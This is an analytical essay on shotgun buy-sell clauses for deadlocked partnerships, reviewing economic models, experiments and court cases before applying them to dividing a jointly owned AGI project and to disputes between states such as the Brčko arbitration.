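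The partners are less certain to separate when only one of them knows the company's value. In the model, the uninformed partner never voluntarily names a buy-or-sell price, because the informed partner would always pick the better side of the deal. The informed partner sometimes does name one. Suppose the partners have equal shares, the company could be worth anything up to $100 million under joint ownership, and sole ownership would add $20 million. By the model's formulas, the informed partner names a buy-or-sell price only if the company is worth between about $28 million and $72 million. In that range, the other partner would refuse more than half of all plain offers, since accepting more often would reward the informed partner for lying about the value. If sole ownership would add more than about $36 million, the informed partner always makes a plain offer.

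Brooks and colleagues tested a simpler version on 116 students at the University of Alberta, who played 16 rounds after eight practice rounds. In each round, two players owned equal shares of a company that had a three-quarters chance of being worth 150 tokens and a one-quarter chance of being worth 400. The company was worth 100 tokens more if either player owned all of it. One player picked one of six prices and offered to buy at that price, offered to sell at it, or let the other player choose whether to buy or sell at it. The other player then responded.

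In theory, a player who didn't know the company's value did best by offering 105 for the other half. If the company was worth 150, the other player's half was worth 75, so the offer was attractive, and it left the buyer with 145, including the 100 that separating added. If the company was worth 400, the other player would refuse the offer, and the player who made it would keep a half worth 200. The player averaged 158.75 with this offer, compared with 125 from the best buy-or-sell price. But whenever the company was worth 400, the players didn't separate and lost the extra 100.

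| Who knew the value | Value under joint ownership | Plain offers | Pairs that failed to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 150 | 94% | 14% |
| Both players | 400 | 91% | 16% |
| Only the player receiving the offer | 150 | 84% | 24% |
| Only the player receiving the offer | 400 | 84% | 51% |
| Only the player making the offer | 150 | 62% | 26% |
| Only the player making the offer | 400 | 72% | 39% |

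The players avoided the clause much as the model predicts, and failures were worst where it predicts they would be. But 15% of pairs with equal information also failed to separate, where the model predicts none. Brooks and colleagues suggest that some players refused offers they considered unfair. Informed players also named buy-or-sell prices far more often than the model predicts, since it predicts they never will in this version of the game.

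They argue from these results that the clause should be compulsory when partners have similar abilities and finances. The experiment gives this only limited support, because each pair had one offer and no chance to reply. Real partners can bargain for months, and a partner that refuses a poor offer can itself trigger the clause.

A partner can also avoid the clause by buying the other partner. Carlsberg and the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle (S&N) jointly owned Baltic Beverages, which ran 19 breweries and led the Russian beer market. In 2007, instead of naming a price for the venture under their agreement's shotgun clause, Carlsberg joined with Heineken to bid for all of S&N. John Nicolson, an S&N executive who chaired the venture, complained that Carlsberg hoped to get it "on the cheap". He had an interest in a higher bid, but his complaint fits the model, since a takeover offer carried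 no risk that Carlsberg would have to sell.

S&N asked arbitrators in Stockholm to rule that Carlsberg had breached their agreement, but accepted the takeover in 2008, before the ruling was due. A contract could close this gap by letting one partner's bid for the other trigger the buyout clause. The target could then choose to buy the bidder's share of the venture or sell its own.

### Fear of naming the wrong price

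Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, offer a different explanation of why the clause goes unused. Most models assume that A knows how likely each possible valuation by B is. Bauch and Riedel assume that A has only a rough idea of those probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. A therefore names a price of exactly half its valuation whenever that valuation is near the middle of the range. A then gets only that half, while B can choose whichever side of the deal suits it better.

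Only a partner with a very high or very low valuation expects to profit from going first, and there are fewer such partners when uncertainty is greater. Bauch and Riedel consider this useful because it discourages a partner from ending a working venture for selfish reasons.

Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, since over 90% of the Alberta students avoided the clause even when both knew exactly what the company was worth. It also explains a delay better than a long deadlock, because a partner that can secure half its valuation should still trigger the clause once its share of the blocked company is worth less than that. The two explanations lead to different advice. If partners avoid the clause to keep more of the gain, a contract could make it compulsory, but that could end ventures that would have stayed together because the partners feared naming a price.

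Caution may make a shotgun clause work better when partners do use it. In theory, an auction between the partners always gives the company to the one who values it most, while a shotgun sometimes doesn't. *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory* (Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal, 2012) found that many people named their true valuations, especially under the shotgun, so the shotgun did slightly better than the auction at giving the company to the partner who valued it most.

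Oechssler and Roomets (2023), in *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, found the opposite, also by a small margin. They had 220 people at the University of Heidelberg divide an asset that would pay €20 or nothing, depending on the colour of a marble drawn from a bag. Nobody knew how many marbles of each colour the bag held, so they couldn't calculate the odds, as with a start-up developing a new product. The auction and the shotgun each gave the asset to the person who valued it more in at most two-thirds of cases, but the mistakes lost only 15% to 17% of the possible gain.

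Free bargaining did much worse. Pairs had five minutes to chat and exchange proposals, and 32% failed to agree, even though neither player received anything for the asset without a deal. In earlier experiments with known values or known odds, fewer than 10% failed. Oechssler and Roomets suspect that the unknown odds caused the higher failure rate. Together, these experiments suggest that having a procedure partners can't refuse matters more than whether it is a shotgun or an auction, particularly when nobody can estimate what the company is worth.

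### Who should name the price?

Most shotgun clauses let either partner name the price. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) finds that this produces unfair and inefficient results when only one partner knows the company's value. *Shotguns and Deadlocks* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) proposes that courts faced with deadlocked owners should order a shotgun buyout and make the better-informed owner name the price.

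Suppose a company has a three-quarters chance of being worth $250 million to a sole owner and a one-quarter chance of being worth $500 million, and only one of its two equal owners knows which. If the uninformed owner has to name the price, it should choose $125 million for a half. When the company is worth $500 million, the informed owner buys and has $375 million left after paying, three times what the seller gets. If the informed owner names the price instead, it can't know whether the other will buy or sell, so it gains nothing on average by lying, and an honest price gives each owner half the company's value.

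In theory, the informed owner could name an honest price, but could also name the same average price whatever the company was worth, and the other owner would learn nothing from it. Landeo and Spier therefore tested the proposal in a laboratory. Informed players who had to name a price did reveal the value, and the two sides received similar amounts, whereas the amounts were unequal when uninformed players had to go first.

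A judge who orders a shotgun buyout is better informed than the lawyers who draft a shotgun clause, because by the time of the order it is clear which owner runs the business and which is short of money. A shotgun buyout is also cheaper than a public sale. At TransPerfect, it would have spared the founders an auction that brought in their leading competitor, but there would have been no outside bids to check the price against.

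The proposal is harder to apply when one owner is the better manager. Suppose both know that the company is worth $500 million under A and $400 million under B. If A goes first, it can name $201 million for a half. B sells, because buying would leave it with only $199 million, and A is left with $299 million after paying B. If B goes first, it can name $249 million, and A buys and is left with $251 million. The price is therefore fairer when the weaker manager names it. But the owner who runs the company is often both the better manager and the better informed, so the rule that the better-informed owner should name the price conflicts with the rule that the weaker manager should. Landeo and Spier suggest protecting the other owner in the contract, for example with an extra payment if the buyer later resells the company for more.

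Brooks and colleagues find that an owner with both advantages wants to use the clause. In their model, that owner captures the whole gain, and the other partner ends up no better off than in the deadlock. The partner best placed to exploit the clause therefore has good reason to trigger it, even though partners with equal abilities may not use it.

A court also has to make sure that whoever names the price can and will pay. In *Decker v. Decker*, a Wisconsin case from 2006, Frederick Decker named a price almost three times what his brother David's stake was worth. David agreed to sell, but Frederick refused to pay. The trial court eventually ordered Frederick to sell to David at fair market value.

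A seller who receives a fair price may still be liable for the company's debts. In *Haley v. Talcott* (2004), the two owners of a company that held a restaurant's premises had personally guaranteed its $720,000 loan. Their contract had an exit procedure, but it would have left the departing owner liable for the loan, so the Delaware court ordered the company dissolved.

### Low offers and staged deadlocks

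Courts generally enforce shotgun clauses. In *Valinote v. Ballis* (2002), the American federal judge Frank Easterbrook explained that the prospect of having to either buy or sell at the price one names "keeps the first mover honest". The Vienna Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in 2009. The Paris Court of Appeal had already rejected the argument that such a clause is a disguised way to expel a partner, because the partners had freely agreed to it.

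Easterbrook's reasoning fails if only one partner can afford to buy, since that partner can name a low price with no risk of having to sell at it. American courts have disagreed about whether a partner may do this. In *Johnson v. Buck* (1976), a Texas court cancelled a sale after finding that the buyer had offered less than market value because it knew its partner couldn't pay. But the buyer had also given false information about the business, so the case doesn't show that a low price alone is enough to cancel a sale.

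In *Larken Minnesota v. Wray* (1995), a federal court in Minnesota accepted a bid clearly below market value because the contract allowed it. A New York court took the same view in *D'Angelo v. Leone* (2007), reasoning that the owners could have negotiated protection for the poorer owner but hadn't. An Ohio court was stricter in 2000, holding that a partner who uses its position for financial gain still owes a duty to the other, even when it follows the contract.

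Courts seem more willing to punish concealment than a low price. In *Blue Chip Emerald v. Allied Partners* (2002), the managing owner of a company with one building in New York bought out its equal partner. Two weeks later the building sold for at least two and a half times the value used in the buyout. The court held that the manager had breached its duty to disclose what it knew, and that the bought-out partner could not have waived that duty without the relevant information. This helps a misled partner, but not one that knows the price is too low and can't raise the money to buy.

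A rich partner can also cause a deadlock when the other partner is short of cash. If the clause takes effect when the board fails to adopt a budget, for example, A can vote against a reasonable budget at a time when B can't afford to buy. In *T-Mobile (UK) v. Bluebottle Investments* (2003), an English court held on the facts that a party could not misuse an exit clause in this way. Fleischer and Schneider argue that German courts could similarly treat a trigger as not having occurred if a partner caused it in bad faith. B would still have to prove A's motive, which is difficult because a staged disagreement can look just like a real one.

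The poorer partner is safer relying on the contract than on a later lawsuit. Contracts commonly give it 30 to 60 days to find the money, and in Valinote's company the period was 30 days. If no lender will accept the business as security, the contract can let the buyer pay in instalments or out of later profits, although the seller then bears the risk that the business fails. The contract can also let the poorer partner bring in an outside investor, or prohibit any buyout until the project is established.

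Fleischer and Schneider are sceptical of requiring the price to be a good-faith estimate of market value, because that term is hard to apply. A poorer partner that expects a low offer can also make the first offer itself. In the $500 million example, B could name $249 million for a half, and A would normally prefer to buy. But if A sold instead, B would owe money it didn't have. The contract therefore needs to cancel B's offer in that case, or B may lose more by offering first than by waiting.

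### Can an unused clause still work?

Defenders of the shotgun clause reply that it is useful mainly because partners will negotiate to avoid it. Fleischer and Schneider hold that rational partners are more inclined to resume negotiations when they face an uncertain and final outcome. On this view, the clause works best when nobody uses it, so the NAREIT survey is not evidence that it fails.

Landeo and Spier show how a clause could affect a sale price without being used. In the example of the company worth $400 million in deadlock and $500 million under one owner, either partner would accept anything above $200 million for its half and pay anything below $300 million for the other's. With a shotgun clause, neither would accept less than $250 million or pay more, because either could get that price by triggering the clause. The partners then agree on $250 million, and an observer sees only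 an ordinary sale.

Brooks and colleagues reach a less favourable result because they assume that a refused offer leaves the partners deadlocked, whereas Landeo and Spier assume that either partner can then use the clause. A variation in Brooks and colleagues' paper nearly reconciles the two results. If B expects to get $250 million through the clause, but only after a delay that reduces its value by 10%, B should accept $225 million today. A still prefers a plain offer, but now gains from it only because B would lose value by waiting. A faster buyout procedure would therefore make plain offers fairer, even if the partners never used the clause.

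No field data show how often this happens. A proper test would compare ventures with and without the clause and measure how many deadlocks ended, how quickly and at what price. The 2007 survey recorded only how often partners used the clause.

The deterrence argument also assumes that the threat is equally serious for both partners. If B can raise only $150 million, A can threaten to trigger the clause at $151 million. B should then accept an ordinary offer of $155 million, even though it would have refused anything below $200 million without the clause. A partner that could never afford to buy may give way on every dispute to keep the other from triggering the clause. Fleischer and Schneider think a German court might strike the clause down in such a case. In a survey, that partner's venture would look the same as one in which the clause had encouraged a fair settlement.

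## Whether a share in an AGI project could be priced, paid for and handed over

A buyout of A and B's project would need a price, and A, which runs the laboratory, knows much more than B about what the project's models can do. Brooks and colleagues expect a similar imbalance in ordinary partnerships, because investors who take little part in running a business tend to know less about what it is worth. B can read the accounts, but they record past sales, while most of the project's value may lie in a model that A is still training. A may have early results that point to a breakthrough, or may know that its last three large experiments failed.

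Making A name the price, as Landeo and Spier propose for the better-informed owner, would not protect B much, because A is probably also better at running a laboratory. B could insist that its own experts see every model and test result from the day either partner gives notice, but A could postpone a revealing test until after the sale. A later payment would cover part of that risk if, for example, A owed B more when a model met an agreed standard within three years of the buyout. Some investments already depend on such events. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose headline uses Singapore dollars, US$35 billion of Amazon's US$50 billion investment in OpenAI depends on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. But once A owned the whole project, it would decide what to train and when to test it, and it would save money by delaying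 until the three years had passed.

Even two equally well-informed partners would struggle to keep a price current. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that they reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, fell to $73.85 six days later and were at a record $122.18 on 3 December. A price fixed at the low point would have been about 40% below the market eight days later.

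In a shotgun buyout, a change in the project's value after one partner names a price helps the other, which chooses whether to buy or sell. Suppose A names a fair price of $50 million for a half share, and B has 30 days to answer. If the half share rises to $65 million, B buys and gains $15 million, and if it falls to $35 million, B sells and gains the same amount. A loses $15 million either way, so it has another reason not to name a price. A shorter deadline would reduce A's loss, but it would also give B less time to raise the money.

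### What half would cost

No AGI joint venture has a market price, but investors have put values on two leading AI developers. One of the four figures comes from stock-exchange trading, two from completed investment deals, and one from an unnamed source who spoke to reporters. The price of a half share is calculated by dividing each figure by two.

| Company and date | Kind of figure | Whole company | Half |
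|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3 December 2026 | Stock-market price | $1.63 trillion | $815 billion |
| Anthropic, 18 November 2026 | Agreed price of its first public share sale, counting shares still owed to staff and others | $1.5 trillion | $750 billion |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Reported from an unnamed source | $1.25 trillion | $625 billion |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Agreed in a completed funding round | $852 billion | $426 billion |

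The December figure appears to leave out the shares still owed to staff and others. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the company at $1.1 trillion without those shares at the November price, so including them in December would raise the price of half the company to roughly $1.1 trillion. No one has offered to buy all of Anthropic at the market price, which comes from trades in small numbers of shares. The reported OpenAI figure is the least certain of the four. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) says the company first sought a $1.5 trillion valuation.

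A private sale of a half share to one partner would take far more money than the largest initial public offering on record, in which Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from investors around the world. Half of Anthropic would cost ten times that amount at the December price, and half of OpenAI would cost more than five times that amount at its March valuation.

Paying in instalments would not help much. Spreading $815 billion over ten years, without interest, would take $81.5 billion a year. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, so the instalments would take all of it. Anthropic also made an operating loss in the third quarter and has committed nearly $900 billion to future computing. The sole owner of a similar project would have to meet such commitments as well as pay for the other half.

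The partners could lower the price if B sold its votes but kept its right to half of whatever the project earns, so that A paid only for control. General Motors did nearly this in Shanghai when it gave up equal control by selling only 1% of the venture. But B would then depend on A to report the profits honestly and not shift them into A's other businesses, and B would have no say over a technology that could ruin its own business.

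### When losing control does harm

Most models of a buyout assume that the partner who sells is not harmed by the other partner owning the company. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) drops that assumption and considers one seller and several possible buyers, each of whom suffers if a rival gets the object. Refusing to take part does not protect a buyer, because the seller can still sell to a rival.

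Suppose two countries each value a weapon at 40 and would each lose 60 if the other had it. The seller can charge one of them up to 100, its own 40 plus the 60 it avoids losing. The other suffers the harm and pays nothing. But the seller can make more by keeping the weapon and charging each country 60 for not selling it to the other, which brings in 120. The seller doesn't need to know what each buyer would pay for this result to hold. In one of the paper's examples, two buyers each value the object at anywhere from 0 to 100, and the harm each would do to the other covers the same range. By the paper's formulas, the seller can collect at least 37.5 from each, even from a buyer with no chance of getting the object.

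Jehiel and colleagues had in mind Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. It agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 alone it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them. Ukraine had other reasons to disarm, including the cost of maintaining the arsenal, so the case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

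Their model has no co-owners, but the idea extends to them. In an invented example, A and B's project is worth 80 while they own it jointly, or 40 each, and would be worth 100 to either as sole owner. Both partners know this. If the partner that loses the project suffers no harm, the one that sets the price in a shotgun buyout will set it at 50 for a half share. Each partner then ends with 50 whether it buys or sells, which is 10 more than it had under joint ownership.

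Now suppose that losing control does the loser 60 worth of harm, perhaps because its other products depend on the models. At a price of 50, the chooser would buy and end with 50, since selling would leave it with minus 10. It is indifferent at a price of 80, where selling leaves it with 80 less the harm of 60, and buying leaves it with 100 less the price of 80. Both partners end with 20, half of what they had before, so neither triggers the clause.

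If the harm is *h*, the chooser is indifferent at a price of (100 + *h*)/2, and each partner ends with (100 − *h*)/2.

| Harm to the loser | Price of a half | Each partner ends with | Better than keeping 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| 10 | 55 | 45 | Yes |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | No difference |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | No |
| 120 | 110 | −10 | No |

A buyout leaves the partners better off only if the harm is smaller than the 20 that sole ownership adds. When the harm is 60, they do better if nobody uses the clause, because using it would leave them with 40 between them instead of 80. This changes if the deadlock itself destroys value. If the blocked project is worth only 30, each partner has 15 and would trigger the clause to get 20. The clause can still end a ruinous deadlock, but both partners end up much poorer than before the dispute.

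The clause becomes dangerous when one partner is short of money. B pays for the project, but its funds may be tied up in data centres. If B can raise only 30, A can name a price of 31. B can't buy, so it has to sell and ends with minus 29, while A ends with 69. The buyout gains A 29 but leaves the two partners 40 worse off in total. B would do better to pay A at least 29 not to use the clause, and A could demand more. Like Ukraine, A would then be paid for a transfer that never takes place.

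The partners can make a buyout attractive again by reducing the harm to the loser. Suppose the loser keeps a lasting licence to the models, which cuts its loss from 60 to 10 but lowers the value of sole ownership from 100 to 95. The price is then 52.5 and each partner ends with 42.5. This works only if the loser trusts the licence. Jehiel and colleagues treat the harm as fixed because a buyer may later renegotiate its promises about how it will use what it bought. Two firms can at least ask a court to enforce a licence to a named model. But that model may be out of date within a year, and if the licence covers every future model, A has less reason to pay for control.

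### When the law lets only one partner buy

The partners' price takes no account of harm to anyone else, such as customers who would face a monopoly, but government authorities can block a sale to prevent such harm. A competition authority might refuse to let B take over a leading laboratory if B already dominates cloud computing. A national-security authority might refuse to let B control the models if B is foreign. Either authority might have accepted B as half-owner because A could veto B's decisions.

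Fleischer and Schneider list exploiting such limits among the ways a partner can abuse a shotgun clause. If A knows that the law bars B from buying, A no longer risks having to sell at the price it names. This leaves B worse off than a partner that is only short of money. In the illustration, when B could raise 30, A had to name a price above 30. If the law bars B from buying, A can name 1 and keep 99. If losing control also does B harm worth 60, B ends with minus 59.

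A law that requires a local partner to hold at least half of a joint venture can lead to equal ownership. It can also prevent that ownership from ending fairly, because the foreign partner can never buy out the local one.

Uncertain approval causes a different problem. Suppose B has 30 days to respond to A's price, but the authority takes six months to decide. B must promise to buy before it knows whether the purchase will be allowed. If the authority refuses, the price is six months old and the partners still own the project together. B could seek approval in advance, but an authority may not want to rule on a purchase that might never happen, and a government can change its rules after the partners sign.

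A safer contract would suspend the shotgun clause whenever either partner is unable to buy. Alternatively, it could let the barred partner choose a substitute buyer that the authority accepts, or give that partner a put option at an appraised price. A substitute would need to inspect A's unpublished methods before committing hundreds of billions of dollars, and A could reasonably object if the substitute were a rival. The put option avoids both problems and protects B from a price of 1, but the partners would again need to find someone who can value the project.

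### What changes hands

The partners in an AGI company can transfer shares by signing a document, but most of what makes the company valuable is harder to transfer. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, including a partner that is selling its share, and much of the knowledge needed to build the next model exists only in the heads of the staff.

If B buys, it gets the weights, the code and the right to offer the researchers jobs, which they can refuse. Those who go back to A know which experiments worked and which were a waste of money, so A could build a similar model without taking any files. The contract can forbid A to rehire them for a time or to use the project's methods, but B would find it hard to prove that A's next model relied on them, so the sole ownership B paid for may give it only a temporary lead over A.

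If A buys B out, it keeps its researchers, but the weights may be on B's computers, where B's engineers could copy them before A moves them. If A has nowhere else to run them, it may have to keep renting from B, which could then raise the rent or threaten to end the lease. Either partner could therefore keep a copy when it sells, and each would have to allow for that risk when deciding what to pay.

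### One copy each

Because models are easy to copy, the partners also have an option that owners of a factory do not. They could end the venture and each keep a copy of the weights, the code and the training data. Nobody would have to value the models or raise $815 billion, and neither partner would lose access to them. The partners would still have to divide the cash and the computers, but the computers have market prices.

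They would then have two competing projects. Suppose competition leaves each project worth 30. That is less than the 40 each partner has in a working joint venture, but more than the 20 each would have after a shotgun buyout with a harm of 60. If deadlock reduces the joint project's value from 80 to 50, each partner's half is worth 25, and both would rather split. A split is better than a buyout by a much larger margin for a partner that cannot afford to buy, or that the law bars from buying, because it keeps 30 instead of ending below zero.

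The two copies would not be equally useful. A would have most of the researchers but too few computers, while B would have enough computers but few of the researchers. B could sell the existing model but might be unable to build its successor. A could agree to train B's staff for a year, though it would be training a competitor.

A split makes most sense when the partners want different things from the same model, for instance when A wants to continue research and B wants to sell products, or when several other companies already have models as good as theirs, so that one more competitor changes little. It is much riskier if the joint project is ahead of everyone else. The two successors would have a reason to hurry and shorten their safety tests, and thieves would have two places to steal the weights from. Each partner would also lose its veto over the model's release. They could agree that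 neither will publish the weights without the other's consent, but if one did so anyway, damages could not undo the release.

The right to split can itself cause a deadlock, because a partner that expects to win the race to AGI after a split has a reason to block the board until the clause applies. The contract could reduce this incentive by letting each partner take only the last model that both had approved for release and requiring them to delete anything newer.

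It would be hard to prove that a model had been deleted, even though ordering the deletion is easy. An inspector can watch someone wipe a disk but cannot tell from that whether other disks hold copies. To show that the model no longer exists, the partners would need a complete record of every copy made since training began, including backups, partly trained versions and copies on customers' machines. They would also have to look for smaller models trained on the large model's answers, since these can preserve some of its abilities. The code and data could be used to train a similar model, so the partners would have to delete those too or monitor any computers large enough to repeat the training.

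All of this is easier if the partners prepare before the first training run. They could keep the weights encrypted in a facility that both guard, and split the key so that neither can use it alone. If either partner then destroyed its part and no spare existed, the encrypted file would be useless. But computers must decrypt the weights to run the model. Both partners would therefore also have to supervise the machines that run it, because one unnoticed copy of the decrypted weights would defeat the arrangement.

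### When the partners are states

When the partners are two firms, most of these obstacles concern money and legal drafting. Losing control may harm a firm greatly, but the harm cannot be much larger than the value of the firm's other business, and its shareholders can protect themselves by also owning shares in the winner. Courts can order the winner to honour a licence. If the partners can lower the price by selling only voting rights, or can bring in other investors, a buyout is still conceivable even at today's valuations.

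A large state can tax and borrow, so it may find the money more easily than any firm. But if AGI gives its owner a military advantage, losing control of the project threatens the other state's security, and that state's citizens cannot insure themselves by buying a share in the winning state. Money could compensate the losing state only if its government believed that some sum made up for being defenceless. In the last row of the table on harm, which describes this case, losing control does 120 of harm. The chooser is then indifferent only at a price of 110, which is more than the whole project is worth, and both partners end up below zero.

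The state that hosts the computers can also pass a law barring the other from buying, and after selling its own share it could refuse to let the weights leave. Two states might therefore prefer to take a copy each, because each fears the other's exclusive control more than it values its own. But if they founded the project to keep the technology under joint control, a split would defeat its purpose. Destroying the models would protect each state from the other, much as eliminating Ukraine's arsenal settled its neighbours' fears of a sale, but it would be harder to verify because copies of a file are far harder to count than missiles.

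States can also remain joint owners when there is little left to own. France and four other European countries founded Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations. Sweden left a year later, and Iran took over its 10% in 1975. Iran held this stake through Sofidif, a holding company that owned a quarter of Eurodif and was itself 60% French and 40% Iranian. Iran also lent more than $1 billion for the plant, which was in France. According to ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, the plant stopped production in May 2012, and a decree of February 2020 ordered its decommissioning. The *Annual Activity Report 2025* of Orano, the French state-controlled nuclear company, still lists Sofidif at the end of 2025, with Orano holding 60%. The full name it gives for Sofidif describes it as a Franco-Iranian company.

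The survival of the holding company shows that a joint holding can outlast its main asset by more than 13 years. It does not prove that Iran tried to sell and that France stopped it, and the list does not name the owner of the other 40%. Sweden left more easily because the plant had not yet produced anything and another state was willing to take its place. A state would similarly find it easiest to leave an AGI project before the first powerful model existed, when its share was still cheap and nobody's security yet depended on who held it.

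## Whether states accept a tie-break that goes against them

A tie-break between two states that jointly own a project is much harder to enforce than one between two firms. Firms can rely on courts to enforce a tie-break in their contract, and a court can even put a deadlocked company under a custodian, as happened at TransPerfect.

An international court can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented to its authority. States can consent to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court in The Hague, either for a particular case or in an earlier treaty. Even if a state loses, most of its property is protected from seizure. Foreign courts may seize what it uses for business, such as a cargo of oil, but not its embassies or warships, and usually not its central bank's reserves. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing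 creditors to register a charge on Villa Vigoni, a German cultural centre near Lake Como. A state's AI laboratory would probably have the same protection, particularly if its armed forces used the models, and no court could appoint a custodian to run it.

The losing state therefore usually has to carry out the ruling itself, and it may dispute an award for generations. Arbitrators fixed the border between Venezuela and what is now Guyana in 1899. Venezuela calls the award void, and the NUS Centre for International Law's *ICT Bulletin Issue 5* (2026) reports that the ICJ heard arguments about the award's validity in May 2026. The border is still where the arbitrators put it, because Britain, and later Guyana, already governed the land and needed nothing from Venezuela.

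### Refusing to name an arbitrator

After the Second World War, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania signed peace treaties with an escalation ladder for disputes. If direct talks failed, a dispute went to three of the Allies' ambassadors, who had two months to resolve it. Either side could then demand a commission with one representative from each party and a third member from a neutral country. If the parties could not agree on the third member within a month, the UN Secretary-General could appoint one. The commission's majority decision would bind both sides.

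The clause had a neutral, a deadline and an appointing authority, but it still failed. When several Allied governments accused the three countries of violating the treaties, the three denied that any dispute existed and refused to name their representatives. The UN General Assembly, which was concerned about human rights there, asked the ICJ for advice. In March 1950 the court advised by eleven votes to three that the three governments had to make the appointments (*Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (First Phase)*, 1950), but thirty days later none of them had done so.

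The judges then had to advise whether the Secretary-General could appoint the third member anyway, which would have produced a commission of two. In the ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 18 July 1950 (second phase)* (1950), they answered by eleven votes to two that he could not. They read his power strictly because it came only from the treaties. These let him help parties who could not agree on a third member, and the judges considered a complete refusal to take part much more serious. They also objected that a commission of two could decide only unanimously, whereas the treaties provided for a majority. The refusal breached the treaties, but it did not extend the Secretary-General's power beyond what the parties had granted.

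A reasonable argument supported the opposite answer. Two votes out of a possible three are also a majority, and the judges' reading let a government disable the procedure by breaking its own promise. Supporters of that view warned that many other treaties used the same wording. The judges replied that a refusal was unlikely, because a party normally wants its own member on the panel. They added that a few treaties provided for refusal, which showed that states knew they had to write the rule down.

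One more sentence letting the Secretary-General fill any seat a party left empty would have closed the gap. The ICC's arbitration rules include such a provision for companies. A complete commission could then have ruled, but governments that denied there was a dispute would probably have ignored its ruling too.

### A presiding arbitrator who could decide alone

A better-designed tribunal settled a dispute over Brčko, a town on the Sava river in northern Bosnia. The 1995 Dayton peace agreement ended the Bosnian war and divided the country into two self-governing "entities", Republika Srpska for the Serbs and a Federation of Bosniacs and Croats. Brčko connects the two halves of Republika Srpska and is also the Federation's route north to Croatia. Neither side would give it up, so they agreed to binding arbitration. The entities were not sovereign states, but each had its own armed forces and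 they had just fought a war.

Each entity named one arbitrator (Brcko Arbitral Tribunal, 1997). The two arbitrators could not agree on a third, so the President of the ICJ appointed Roberts Owen, an American, to preside. The parties had also agreed that Owen's decision would be final if the three could not form a majority. The parties expected their own arbitrators to take sides, and without that rule the tribunal could have deadlocked as the parties had.

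Republika Srpska tried to stop the case. Its arbitrator did not attend the first conference, in August 1996, and its officials argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because no map showed the disputed part of the boundary. In December its government announced that it was withdrawing and revoked its arbitrator's appointment, but the tribunal scheduled a hearing anyway. In January 1997 Republika Srpska came to the hearing in Rome with three lawyers and nine witnesses, and its arbitrator also attended. If it had stayed away, Owen could still have ruled after hearing only the Federation's case. On the last day of deliberations, both entities' arbitrators refused to sign the award, and Owen issued it without them.

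Republika Srpska had named its arbitrator before it began to obstruct the case, so its boycott could not stop the tribunal from being formed. In 1950 the ICJ had distinguished this situation from one in which a party never makes an appointment. The Dayton agreement itself let the ICJ's President fill only the third seat, and the peace treaties had a similar limit, but the arbitration rules that Dayton adopted include a procedure for filling a party's empty seat.

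### What made the ruling stick

The 1997 award put Brčko under an international supervisor instead of giving it to either side. The supervisor's orders overrode conflicting local law. Republika Srpska and the Federation had both promised to carry out the award without delay. But Republika Srpska's authorities obstructed almost all of the supervisor's measures in the first year, according to *Brcko What Bosnia Could Be*, a report by the conflict research organisation Crisis Group. The Federation also failed to meet some of its obligations.

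The tribunal therefore wrote its final ruling to depend less on the losers' cooperation. The Brcko Arbitral Tribunal's *Arbitral Tribunal for Dispute Over Inter-Entity Boundary in Brcko Area, Final Award* (1999) created a new district government. The award treated both entities as having transferred their powers in the district to this government from a date that the supervisor would choose, so neither parliament had to vote for the transfer. Until then, existing laws stayed in force and the entities still had to pay salaries and pensions, so a delay would not leave the town without a government.

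The award also deterred further obstruction, because the tribunal kept its jurisdiction and could give the whole district to one entity if the other seriously failed to comply. Republika Srpska had wanted sole control of Brčko, but it was better off with a district that neither entity ran than with one that the Federation ran. The ruling also protected what each side most needed. Serbs kept free passage between the two halves of Republika Srpska, and the Federation kept its road north.

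Foreign troops and police were also in the country. A NATO-led force controlled military movements through the district, which made it harder for either army to retake the town. The tribunal took the threat seriously enough to mention press reports that Republika Srpska's president had spoken of a military response to an adverse ruling.

The Office of the High Representative (OHR), the international body that oversees the peace agreement, says in *Brčko Supervision* that the district's success depended "first and foremost" on local people's willingness to live together. Crisis Group's *Brčko Unsupervised* (2011) describes a district "drowning in corruption and mismanagement", which successive supervisors had failed to stop for more than a decade. But it also reports that Republika Srpska no longer claimed the district, so the resolution of the original dispute had held even though the government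 it created worked badly.

The supervisor stopped intervening in August 2012 but kept all his powers, according to OHR's *Brčko Supervisor Roderick Moore Suspends Functions*. The tribunal also stayed open, and people still turn to it. When Republika Srpska bought a derelict casino in the district, critics claimed the purchase violated the award. OHR's *Brčko District Supervisor Crishock Insists on Full and Faithful Implementation* (2026) replied that only the presiding arbitrator and the tribunal could decide that.

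An arbitration that was supposed to take one year has therefore needed outside support for almost thirty, and that support may not last. N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms* reports that the governments overseeing the peace had still not agreed on a permanent High Representative after Bosnia's October 2026 elections. Sarajevo Times' *Acting High Representative Crishock visits Brcko District’s Election Commission* (2026) shows that the acting High Representative was also Brčko's supervisor. In May the United States told the Security Council that the Office of the High Representative was never meant to be permanent, according to *Demokratija, suverenitet i vladavina prava moraju biti vraćeni BiH*, an article by the Bosnian Serb broadcaster ATV about a report by Republika Srpska's government.

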